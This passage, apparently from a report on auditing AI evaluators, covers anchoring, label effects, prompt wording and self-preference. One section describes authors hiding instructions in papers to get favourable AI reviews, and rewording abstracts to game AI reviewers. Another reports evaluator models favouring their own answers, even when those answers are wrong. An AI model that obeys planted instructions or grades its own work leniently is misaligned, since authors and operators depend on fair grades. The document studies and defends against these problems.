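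This uncertainty matters little to an organisation choosing a prompt. The organisation can leave the consequences out without harming the evaluation, because an evaluator doesn't need to know what will happen to a system to judge whether its answer is safe.

### Showing the evaluator an earlier score

Earlier scores get into prompts more easily than threats do. When a system grades a draft, sends it back and grades the revision, the old score often stays in the record. People who see an earlier verdict tend to shift their own judgement towards it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI evaluators do the same.

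The study used 20 texts of moderate to good quality, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, in three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. In the second, it also described the text as a revision. In the third, it added an attempt number and an earlier score. That score was a random number below 3.99, unrelated to the text, but the prompt presented it as real. The team made 192,000 requests and got 185,271 usable scores.

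The table compares the third condition with the first. Cohen's *d* is the change in a model's average score divided by the typical spread of its scores.

| Evaluator | Change in score | Cohen's *d* | Change in share passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 points |
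| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 points |

Scores fell for seven of the eight models by more than chance would explain, though only barely for two of them. Llama 3.2 3B has the largest *d* because its scores normally vary so little, but few of its verdicts crossed the pass mark. Claude's shift would matter far more to an author. With only 20 texts, the true average drop could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.14 points, but even a 0.25-point drop could make a borderline draft fail.

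The team used two texts to test whether a lower earlier score pulled GPT-4.1's new score down further, and the results differed. On a piece of creative writing, the average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, with almost no difference between earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9. On a summary about relativity, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27, so the new score was roughly 0.8 points lower after a 1.0 than after a 3.9. Two texts are too few to say which pattern is typical. Every earlier score was also below the pass mark, so the results don't show whether a high one would inflate the next grade.

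It also cannot separate the effect of the earlier score from the effect of the attempt count shown beside it. Telling the evaluator that a text is on its fourth attempt might lower the grade even if no earlier score is shown.

The evaluators arguably behaved sensibly, because they had no way to know that the scores were random, and a real earlier score is evidence about quality. Showing them earlier scores is still a problem, because an organisation wants a second grade as a second opinion. If the first score has influenced the second, agreement between the two means less than it seems to. In a revision workflow, the old score also describes a draft that has since changed.

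The team tested the practical effect on 441 advertising campaigns that people had already labelled correctly, taken from a system that checks messages for prohibited content. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of those errors when it graded blind, but only 25 when it saw the wrong label. On the other 219, the team showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 campaigns it had classified correctly when blind. Hiding the first label therefore matters most when the second grading is meant to catch errors in the first.

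### Why a warning is not a substitute

One possible remedy is to leave the earlier score in and tell the evaluator to ignore it. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this on the relativity summary, along with an instruction to analyse each criterion step by step.

| Prompt | Blind score | Score with earlier result shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| With step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
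| With a warning to ignore earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The warning raised the average in the middle column from 3.82 to 4.04, but it raised the blind score by just as much, so the gap remained. An auditor who looked only at the middle column would wrongly think the warning had helped. Testing a remedy therefore requires running the blind condition again with the remedy in place.

The same warning did roughly work on the advertising campaigns, where GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74% with and without the wrong label, give or take about five points. But Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that telling models to ignore details such as a person's race or gender failed to remove the bias and occasionally made it worse. Letting the model consult a copy of itself that had never seen those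 details led to fairer decisions. A warning is worth testing when the information has to stay in the prompt, but deleting the information is more reliable.

### True, false and meaningless labels

A label such as "written by an AI" may also affect a verdict. An auditor can test whether the evaluator relies on the label's content by swapping the labels on two texts, so that both are false. If the evaluator does rely on it, its preference should switch to the other text.

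Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran this test on five small open models. In the main comparisons, one language model had written both summaries of each document, so they were nearly equal in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The evaluators compared 1,000 pairs under four conditions: no labels, labels attributing summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to older software, the same labels swapped, and placebo labels that carried no useful information. The paper calls the second condition "true" labels, though for these pairs the label on summary 2 was false.

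With a prompt that simply asked for a verdict and a short explanation, the evaluators chose summary 1 this often out of 1,000:

| Evaluator | No labels | "True" labels | Swapped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

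Adding labels changed the results greatly, but swapping them had little effect. Mistral chose summary 1 every time, whichever label it carried. If these models had favoured text labelled as a language model's, they should have switched to summary 2 after the swap. Instead, the presence of labels seems to have pushed them towards summary 1. A preference for whichever text came first would produce this pattern, but Tapwal and colleagues say they randomised the order, so the cause is unclear.

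An auditor who compared only the first two columns would have reported a strong bias towards AI writing. The results for the swapped and placebo labels show that this conclusion would have been wrong, which is why the missing control in the experiment on consequences is important.

When the two texts were identical and only the labels differed, the evaluators declared a tie in 976 to 987 of 1,000 cases and split the rest almost evenly. This is some evidence that labels don't sway the evaluators, but an evaluator can declare a tie just because the texts match word for word. With the direct prompt, the same models never declared a tie on the nearly equal pairs, even without labels. Auditors should therefore test the effect of labels on nearly equal pairs as well as identical ones.

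Tapwal and colleagues also tried a prompt that made evaluators write notes with supporting quotations, score from those notes alone, and only then give a verdict. Evaluators using it declared ties on 82% to 94% of the pairs, and labels barely affected their other verdicts. When evaluators judged with swapped labels and then learned the "true" ones, they changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts under this prompt, compared with 76% to 85% under the direct prompt. Nearly all these pairs really were ties, so the prompt still needs testing on pairs with a planted flaw.

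Newer evaluators seem to resist labels better. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 439 pairs of answers, they labeled the worse answer with the name of a strong model and the better one with the name of a weak model. In a separate test, they added a claim that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. They measured how often these changes reversed a verdict, then subtracted how often verdicts changed when the same test was simply repeated. They counted a bias only when the difference was clearly above 5 percentage points, and no model showed one in either test. However, the prompt told the models to ignore the assistants' names, so the result may not hold without that instruction. Labels that name the evaluator's own model also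 raise the problem of self-preference.

A model's resistance can also disappear when a developer adapts it. With the claimed majorities, Qwen3.8-27B had an excess of 6, while two cheaper evaluators built on it, which return a probability instead of written text, had excesses of 26 and 27. An organisation that switches to such a version needs to repeat the test.

### What to remove, and when removal does harm

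Before sending work to an evaluator, an organisation should normally remove:

- what will happen to the work, its author or the system that produced it
- earlier scores, labels and decisions, including the evaluator's own
- attempt numbers, and notes that the item is a revision or an appeal
- the names of authors, institutions, AI models and developers
- other graders' opinions and claims about what most people prefer
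- file names, stored memory and earlier conversation that reveal any of these

It is best to check the full text that reaches the model, since grading software may add some of this automatically.

Hiding too much from an evaluator can make its grades worse. Guerra and colleagues had four of their evaluators rate answers already known to be right or wrong. Right answers scored an average of 1.59 points higher than wrong ones, and 3.30 points higher when the evaluators could also see the correct answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) includes a deliberately extreme case, in which the evaluator receives a worked maths solution without the problem. The evaluator can check the arithmetic but can't tell whether the solution answers the right question.

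Relevant context can also mislead if it is incomplete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), evaluators used an incomplete record to check whether documents were up to date, and they missed faults that the record left out. A warning that the record was incomplete helped GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude catch most of these faults again, but their false alarms also returned to about the level without any record. The test had only 24 pairs, but it suggests that these models switched from trusting the record to disregarding it, when they should have weighed it case by case.

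Revisions are the hardest case, because the earlier comments are both relevant and a source of bias. Suppose a reviewer asked for a larger sample and the authors improved only the writing. An evaluator that hasn't seen the comment may reward the clearer prose, unaware that the authors ignored the main request. But if it sees the whole earlier review, including the score of 3 out of 10, it may mark the new version down regardless of what changed.

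Guerra and colleagues suggest rating an answer blind and then reporting whether the context changes the rating. For a revision, the evaluator can grade the new version without seeing the earlier comments, and the organisation locks that grade. In a new conversation, the evaluator receives those comments, rewritten as a list of requests with no score or recommendation, and reports which ones the authors have met. The evaluator could still infer from a long list that the first review was harsh, but this cannot affect the locked grade. If the organisation also wants a final grade that accounts for the requests, it should record that grade separately, so that anyone can see how far the comments changed it.

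## Steering through the grading prompt and the submitted text

The wording of a grading prompt can sway the evaluator even when the prompt mentions no consequences or earlier scores, and so can the submitted text. Both are forms of steering, in which verdicts change although quality does not. The operator controls the prompt and the submission's author controls the text, which affects the remedy, as Al-Amodi (2026) points out in *Surface or Substance?*. An operator can rewrite a prompt that distorts the grades, but that won't remove a bias triggered by the submitted text.

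### Several prompts for one standard

To test the effect of wording, an auditor writes several prompts that set the same standard, grades the same items with each and reports the spread. The prompts must differ only in wording, which is difficult. Yagubyan used two prompts for the same pairwise decision. One had the model compare the answers on quality, helpfulness, correctness and completeness, while the other had it think step by step about which answer better satisfied the request. If the verdicts differ, the cause could be the list of criteria, the step-by-step thinking or the wording. A cleaner test keeps the rubric identical and rewords only the instructions around it.

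Suppose an auditor grades 200 applications with five such prompts:

| Prompt | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 31% |
| B | 68 | 34% |
| C | 70 | 35% |
| D | 72 | 36% |
| E | 88 | 44% |

The spread is 13 percentage points. The auditor should also count the applications that some prompts accepted and others rejected. Suppose there are 48. Some of those 48 got mixed verdicts by chance, so the auditor also runs prompt C five times. If 18 applications get mixed verdicts in those runs, wording probably accounts for about 30 of the 48.

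### Asking the opposite question

An evaluator that answers yes to "Is this text toxic?" should answer no to "Is this text non-toxic?" In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models such pairs of questions. The models judged whether answers were true, texts were toxic, sentences were grammatical and chatbot replies gave usable help with a prohibited goal. The table shows how often six of the models contradicted themselves.

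| Evaluator | Truth | Prohibited help | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6% | 7% | 3% | 7% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 11% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9% | 11% | 5% | 3% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 5% | 3% | 7% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 18% | 13% | 71% | 4% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59% | 80% | 34% | 92% | 66% |

GPT-5-mini had the lowest average contradiction rate of the 14 models and Llama 3.2 1B the highest. A model that answered at random would contradict itself half the time, so a rate far above 50% means the model usually answered both questions with the same word, as if the negation weren't there. Qwen 2.5 14B did this on toxicity but was among the most consistent models on grammar, so an auditor has to run the test on the task the evaluator will do. Part of a 6% rate could be noise, which an auditor can check by repeating the same question.

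OpenAI's models leaned towards answering no and Meta's Llama models towards answering yes, though always by less than three percentage points. An evaluator that leans towards no will fail more essays when asked "Does this essay meet the standard?" than when asked "Does this essay fall short of the standard?"

The cause of such a bias is hard to identify because, as Huang (2026) notes in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, the verdict, the answer word and its printed position all coincide in a yes-or-no question. A model that seems to favour approval may only favour the word "yes", or whichever option comes first. An auditor can separate these causes by also printing the options in reverse order and by replacing the words with neutral labels.

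### Telling the evaluator to be harsh

Direct instructions have much larger effects. In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues had three models review 400 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, then review them again with a prompt that asked them to recommend rejection and give a low score. On the NeurIPS papers, average scores out of 10 fell from 5.5 to 4.2 for GPT-4o mini, from 4.7 to 3.2 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 4.9 to 3.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

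The scores also bunched together. Gemini 2.0 Flash's typical spread on these papers shrank from 1.0 point to 0.4, so an operator couldn't recover the original grades by adding back the lost points. Because the prompt specified the verdict, this experiment measures how well the model follows instructions more than how harshly it grades. But it shows how easily an operator can produce unfavourable reviews that look like independent assessments.

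### Trying prompts until one gives the wanted answer

An operator can also get the result they want without asking the AI for it, by rewording the prompt until the result appears. Suppose a university wants evidence that a new writing course works. It has an AI grade essays from before and after the course, finds no improvement, rewords the prompt and tries again. If each prompt had an independent 5% chance of showing an improvement that didn't exist, 20 prompts would give a 64% chance of at least one false improvement. The university could then publish the result from that prompt and leave out the other 19.

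*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such a search can succeed. It uses "LLM hacking" to mean any wrong conclusion caused by the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not anyone intended it. Eighteen models labelled texts for 37 social science tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. With five to seven prompts per task, this produced 13 million labels. The team used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

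In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination failed to show it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one produced a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%.

The paper's abstract attributes this to "just a handful of prompt paraphrases", which is misleading. Eighteen models with at least five prompts each give at least 90 combinations per task, so the rates reflect a search across models as well as wordings. They don't show how often someone could get the same result by rewording the prompt for a single model.

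Honest researchers also reached many wrong conclusions in this analysis. For a combination picked at random, the error rate was about 31% with the largest models and 50% with the smallest, giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Results close to the threshold for statistical significance were wrong nearly 70% of the time. The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, so careful prompt writing offers little protection. Searching for a prompt that produces a desired conclusion can still work, because a prompt can change one conclusion without being better or worse on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer labelling errors.

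According to later work, the operator also has choices to make after grading. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) cites a survey by Rao and Callison-Burch of 24 recent papers on AI evaluators, which found that the same verdicts can yield very different agreement figures depending on how researchers treat ties, invalid replies and refusals to judge.

### How much depends on the evaluator and its setup

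Epstein's own experiment measured how much the verdicts depend on who grades and under what rules. It used 378 player actions from nine runs of a wargame about an AI security incident. A player proposes an action and states its chance of success, a referee turns this into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die decides the outcome. Epstein kept every action and die roll fixed and changed only the referee:

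- The rulebook calculated the target from the player's stated odds.
- An AI started from the rulebook's target and could adjust it.
- An AI set the target by itself.
- Four AIs each set a target, and the median counted.

In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and rolled a 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll got a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro set the target itself, it used 12 and no bonus, so the same roll failed.

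Epstein then calculated how much of the variation in the actions' chances of success came from each source, using two AIs (Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and the two methods in which a single AI made the ruling.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The action itself | 34.0% |
| The method | 0.2% |
| Which AI judged | 1.0% |
| The particular pairing of AI and method | 5.6% |
| Everything else | 59.2% |

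The evaluator and its setup account for only 6.8% in total, but this figure can understate their influence because it covers only shifts that made rulings more generous or harsher overall. If two AIs are equally generous but favour different actions, their disagreement is counted under "everything else", along with random noise.

The scoring method affected repeatability much more than the choice of model did. When the AI could only adjust the rulebook's target, a second run changed 2.9% of outcomes for Opus 5 and 6.1% for Gemini. When the AI set the target itself, a second run changed 15.9% for Opus 5 and 13.5% for Gemini. Replacing one AI with the other changed about three percentage points more outcomes than rerunning the same AI did, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference. An operator who wants repeatable grades may therefore gain more from limiting how far the evaluator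 can depart from a fixed scoring rule than from choosing a different model.

Totals can hide most of these changes. The panel of four AIs changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but successes rose only from 271 to 279, because 24 actions went from failure to success and 16 went from success to failure.

Conclusions that depended on few rulings were the easiest to overturn. One of the wargame's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and all four repeat runs changed how often it appeared. Another depended on 190 rulings, and only one repeat run affected it, in a single game. Someone looking for a prompt that produces the conclusion they want is therefore most likely to succeed when that conclusion depends on few rulings.

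All of these results come from one exercise run by Epstein's own organisation, and Epstein acknowledges that they may not carry over to grading with a rubric. The exercise had no correct answers to compare the rulings against, so the most repeatable method may not be the most accurate.

### Fixing the prompt and letting others check it

The main protection against prompt shopping is to settle on the prompt before seeing any results. The operator can develop it on practice items, then save a dated record of the prompt, the model version, the settings and the rule for combining repeated runs. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues recommend registering these choices in advance and reporting every combination tried. If the prompt later proves faulty, the operator should regrade every item with the corrected version and publish both sets of results.

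The operator should also publish the prompt. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, ask conferences to release their system prompts, model versions and details of how the AI fits into the review process. Epstein would add to that list how far the evaluator may depart from the rubric, how often its verdict changes on a second run and how many verdicts support each conclusion. Publishing the prompt too early could help authors tailor their submissions to it. An operator can avoid this by giving the auditor a locked copy before grading starts and publishing the prompt when the round closes.

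Someone who did not write the rubric should grade a random sample without seeing the AI's verdicts. The rubric's author knows what each line was meant to say and may not notice that it can be read another way. Epstein recommended such an audit but had not yet done one on the wargame rulings.

Even a modest sample of human labels can be useful by itself. When Baumann, Röttger and colleagues drew conclusions from 100 human labels alone, about 10% of the nonexistent differences appeared significant. When they combined human and AI labels without a statistical correction, the rate was 30% to 40%. But a sample of 100 misses many real differences.

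### Hidden instructions in papers

Authors can try to influence an evaluator too. In 2025 at least 17 preprints turned out to contain hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for a favourable review. ICLR now treats hiding such instructions as research misconduct.

Test results vary on how well hidden instructions work. When Bonifazi and colleagues added them to their 400 papers, average scores rose by about 0.3 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.4 for Gemini 1.5 Flash but hardly changed for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The instructions sometimes backfired, and GPT-4o mini gave one paper a score of 1 after detecting them. But Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models on 898 papers and concluded that hidden instructions remain highly effective. The instructions could raise a substantial fraction of low-scoring papers to acceptance-level ratings, though the effect differed sharply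 between model families.

GPT-4o mini was the only model in both studies, and the two teams hid the instructions in different ways. Bonifazi and colleagues averaged over all papers, while Li, Xiong and colleagues looked only at papers whose scores could still rise. An organisation therefore can't infer from either study that its own system is safe. It should test the whole system, including the software that extracts text from submitted files, and check that the model receives the same text a person sees on the page.

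### Rewording that raises the score

Rewording is harder to police than hidden instructions because it looks like ordinary editing. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded only the abstracts of 100 papers. Eighty were rejected conference submissions, half of them written by AI, and 20 were articles published in *Nature Communications*. An AI reviewed each version eight times. The team counted a rewording as successful if the average score rose by more than chance would readily explain.

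At least one of three styles of rewording succeeded for about 38% of the conference papers. The successful rewordings raised scores by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. These averages leave out the failures, so the typical paper gained less. With three attempts per paper, chance alone could produce a success for up to 15% of papers, well below the observed 38%.

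The success rate was over 50% for papers that the AI had clearly rejected and under 30% for borderline ones. Some of this difference may be regression to the mean, because a paper with an unluckily low score tends to do better when graded again. The most effective style succeeded on 4 of 20 *Nature Communications* articles with Gemini and 1 of 20 with GPT. The abstracts of these articles make up a smaller share of the text, which may explain the weaker effect.

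Some rewordings exaggerated the papers' claims, and only a language model checked that the faithful paraphrases kept their meaning. But the rest of each paper stayed the same, and the scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation. Since better wording can make a paper clearer but can't make its experiments sounder, this is good evidence that the higher scores were mostly unearned.

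Two other studies found smaller effects from rewriting more of the paper. Baumann, Pei and colleagues had language models rewrite 60 ICLR papers, and AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10 across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model. Hatzel and colleagues found that superficial automatic edits raised the score of 36% of papers. Some of those scores would probably have risen without any edits, because scores also vary between repeated reviews of an unchanged paper.

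Baumann, Pei and colleagues also showed that AI reviews resemble each other more than human ones do. They converted each review into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then measured how similar the lists were, where 1 means identical. For their 60 papers, reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.81 when written by humans and 0.88 when written by AI. AI reviews of different papers were also more alike, at 0.55 for Claude and 0.65 for GPT-5.1, compared with 0.47 for human reviews. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while no comparable phrase appeared in human reviews of even 1% of papers.

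The difference was much smaller among real ICLR 2026 reviews. A detection tool classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated, and these had an average similarity of 0.486 across papers, compared with 0.467 for the rest. The AI scores were also less informative about acceptance. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher human score 82% of the time and the higher AI score 71% of the time. Part of that gap may be because papers usually had more human reviews to average.

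Authors can gain more by gaming AI reviewers than human ones because AI reviewers are more alike. Learning to please one human reviewer helps little with the next, but the abstracts that Li, Zhang and colleagues tailored to one AI model often raised scores from another, though less often than from the model they were tailored to. The abstracts also raised scores under different grading prompts. Keeping a prompt secret therefore gives only limited protection, and adding a second AI reviewer may not help much either.

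### Testing with reworded text

An auditor can measure this weakness by comparing scores on original and reworded text of equal substance:

1. Draw a random sample of past submissions, including rejected and borderline ones.
2. Prepare several rewordings of each that add no results or claims.
3. Have people check the rewordings blind, as in other paired tests, and drop any that change the substance.
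4. Have the evaluator grade each version about eight times, and grade the original in a second batch of eight.
5. Compare the change caused by rewording with the change between the two batches of the original.

Al-Amodi had GPT-4o-mini grade abstracts three times before and three times after an edit. Removing numerical details lowered the average score by 1.97 points out of 100, and adding plausible ones raised it by 1.64. Al-Amodi treats the numbers as surface features, but an evaluator that sees only the abstract has no other evidence of how large a result is. A careful human grader might also prefer the version with figures, so these score changes are weak evidence of bias.

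The auditor should compare average scores rather than rely on repeatability. Li, Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an original abstract gets scores of 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4 and 3, and a reworded one gets a 6 and seven 5s. The average rises from 3.9 to 5.1, and the scores vary less. In a repeat test, the evaluator would therefore look more dependable on the reworded abstract, even though the rewording had steered it.

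The auditor should report both the average gain and the largest gain across the rewordings. The average shows how much authors gain when they edit without the evaluator in mind, and the largest shows how much a determined author might gain. Since the highest of several noisy averages is partly luck, the auditor should grade the top-scoring rewording again and report the new score.

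## Measuring whether an AI evaluator favours its own work

An evaluator can be partial even when nobody steers it, because some of the work it grades may be its own. Developers often have a model compare a set of answers that includes some it wrote. The model shows self-preference if it grades its own output more favourably than the quality warrants. The obvious test is to count how often it picks itself:

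own-answer win rate = comparisons in which the evaluator picks its own answer / comparisons that include its own answer

Counting how often a model picks its own answers is not a reliable test of bias, because some models write better answers than others. A model whose answers are better in 70% of comparisons should pick itself 70% of the time, and an auditor who expected 50% would wrongly call it biased. The count can also miss real bias. If a weak model's answers are better in 20% of comparisons but it picks itself in 40%, it picks itself twice as often as it should, yet the same auditor would see a figure below 50% and find no bias.

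To measure self-preference, an auditor has to separate it from the quality of the answers. Researchers have done this by having other evaluators judge the same answer, by using questions with a known correct answer, and by estimating quality and bias together in a statistical model.

### Holding the answer fixed

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a Stanford study of medical answers, compare how different evaluators rank the same answer. Rank 1 is the best, and the outside evaluators are the models that did not write the answer:

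rank bias = average rank from the outside evaluators − rank from the answer's own evaluator

Suppose five models answer a question and each then ranks all five answers. The other four models rank one model's answer 4th, 5th, 4th and 5th, an average of 4.5, while the model itself ranks it 3rd. Its rank bias is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, meaning it ranked its own answer 1.5 places higher than the others did on average. Its win rate would not show this bias, because an answer in 3rd place beats two of its four competitors, or 50%.

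All five evaluators rank the same text, so a model gets no rank bias merely for writing well.

### Eight evaluators and 620 clinical questions

The Stanford team took 620 questions that practising American doctors had typed into OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, answered every question. Each model then scored all eight answers for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst. The answers carried no names and appeared in random order. The study collected 13,760 judgments, including those from some follow-up tests.

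All eight evaluators favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The table shows the average position each model gave its own answers and the average position the other seven gave them. These averages are calculated from the study's published win rates and average ranks.

| Evaluator | Own placement | Others' placement | Rank bias | Own-answer win rate |
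|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest win rate, but the other evaluators also ranked its answers near the top, so most of those wins were deserved. The two Qwen models ranked their own answers below most competitors' answers, but still higher than any other evaluator did. An auditor who looked only at win rates would miss this self-preference.

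Ansari and colleagues take Opus's middling rank bias as a sign that self-preference doesn't depend on answer quality. That comparison is unreliable because others already place Opus's answers at 2.0, so Opus can raise them by only one position, and its bias of 0.97 is almost the largest it could have shown.

The team also calculated a score bias, which is the score an evaluator gives its own answers minus the average score other evaluators give them. On the five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other evaluators did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competitors. Terra probably marks everyone harshly. An auditor who works with scores needs to subtract each evaluator's general strictness first, which is unnecessary with ranks.

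In another part of the study, the eight models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations and then ranked the transcripts. The average bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the evaluators saw. Qwen 3.5 122B's transcripts ranked first overall after two turns of conversation but last after eight. Its win rate fell from 73% to 30%, but its rank bias stayed positive throughout, at 0.62 after two turns and 0.41 after eight.

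Changing the grading setup made little difference to the bias. When the evaluators ranked answers to 100 of the clinical questions without any criteria, the average bias was 1.26. When they saw which model had written each answer, on 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. The bias also varied little between medical specialties.

The study's main gap is that it has no doctors' verdicts to compare with the models' rankings, because the team had not finished its physician review. GPT-5.6 Sol may be right about its own answers and the other seven evaluators wrong. But the eight models can't each be the only good judge, so the pattern across the whole table is better evidence of self-preference than any single row. Each model answered each question and ranked each set only once, so the narrow confidence interval doesn't cover variation between runs.

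### Checking against a known answer

Questions with a definite answer settle who is right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). They looked at comparisons in which exactly one of the two answers was correct, and calculated two figures:

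legitimate share = times the evaluator picked its own correct answer / times it picked its own answer

harmful rate = times the evaluator picked its own wrong answer / times its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right

Suppose an evaluator and a rival answer 100 such questions, and the evaluator is right on 70 of them. When judging the answers, it picks itself on 60 of those 70 and on 10 of the 30 it got wrong. It has then picked itself 70 times, so an auditor who compared that total with its true success rate would find no bias. The totals match because the 10 wins it wrongly gave itself offset the 10 it earned but failed to give itself. The legitimate share is 60/70, or 86%. The harmful rate is 10/30, meaning that when the evaluator was wrong and its rival was right, it still picked itself a third of the time.

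The study had 11 open models judge their own answers against those of seven rivals, with each pair shown in both orders. Models that solved more problems picked their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly justified. On the maths problems, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself went to correct answers. But when it was wrong and the rival was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B did so 33% of the time.

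Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to prefer their own answer when it is wrong. Qwen's 86% harmful rate probably exaggerates this, because it is an average that counts all seven rivals equally. The rate was 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small, the two strongest rivals. It was 100% against each of the other five, but weak rivals rarely solve a problem that Qwen gets wrong, so those figures must rest on very few problems.

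Letting the evaluators reason in writing before the verdict helped. For Qwen2.5-7B, the harmful rate on the maths problems fell from 57% to 19%.

### Estimating quality and bias together

Most work that organisations grade has no answer key. If people have scored the same answers, an auditor can use regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fit a model whose core is:

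evaluator's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *g* × own + error

Here "own" is 1 if the evaluator wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. *b* measures how closely the evaluator follows the human scores, and *a* measures its general leniency. Self-preference is *g*, the extra credit the evaluator gives its own answer over another answer with the same human score. The full model also has terms for the criterion being graded and for answers by related models from the same developer.

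In the paper's illustration, *a* is 0, *b* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the evaluator gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. If people instead rate the evaluator's answers at 0.3 and the other model's at 0.6, the evaluator gives its own 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.49 and the other model's 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. These nearly equal scores make the evaluator look even-handed, although people rated the other model's answers twice as high.

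The team collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had three trained people rate each one. The same nine models then graded the answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified, two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than the human ratings justified. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but with scores that close, 0.02 can change which of two leading models ranks higher.

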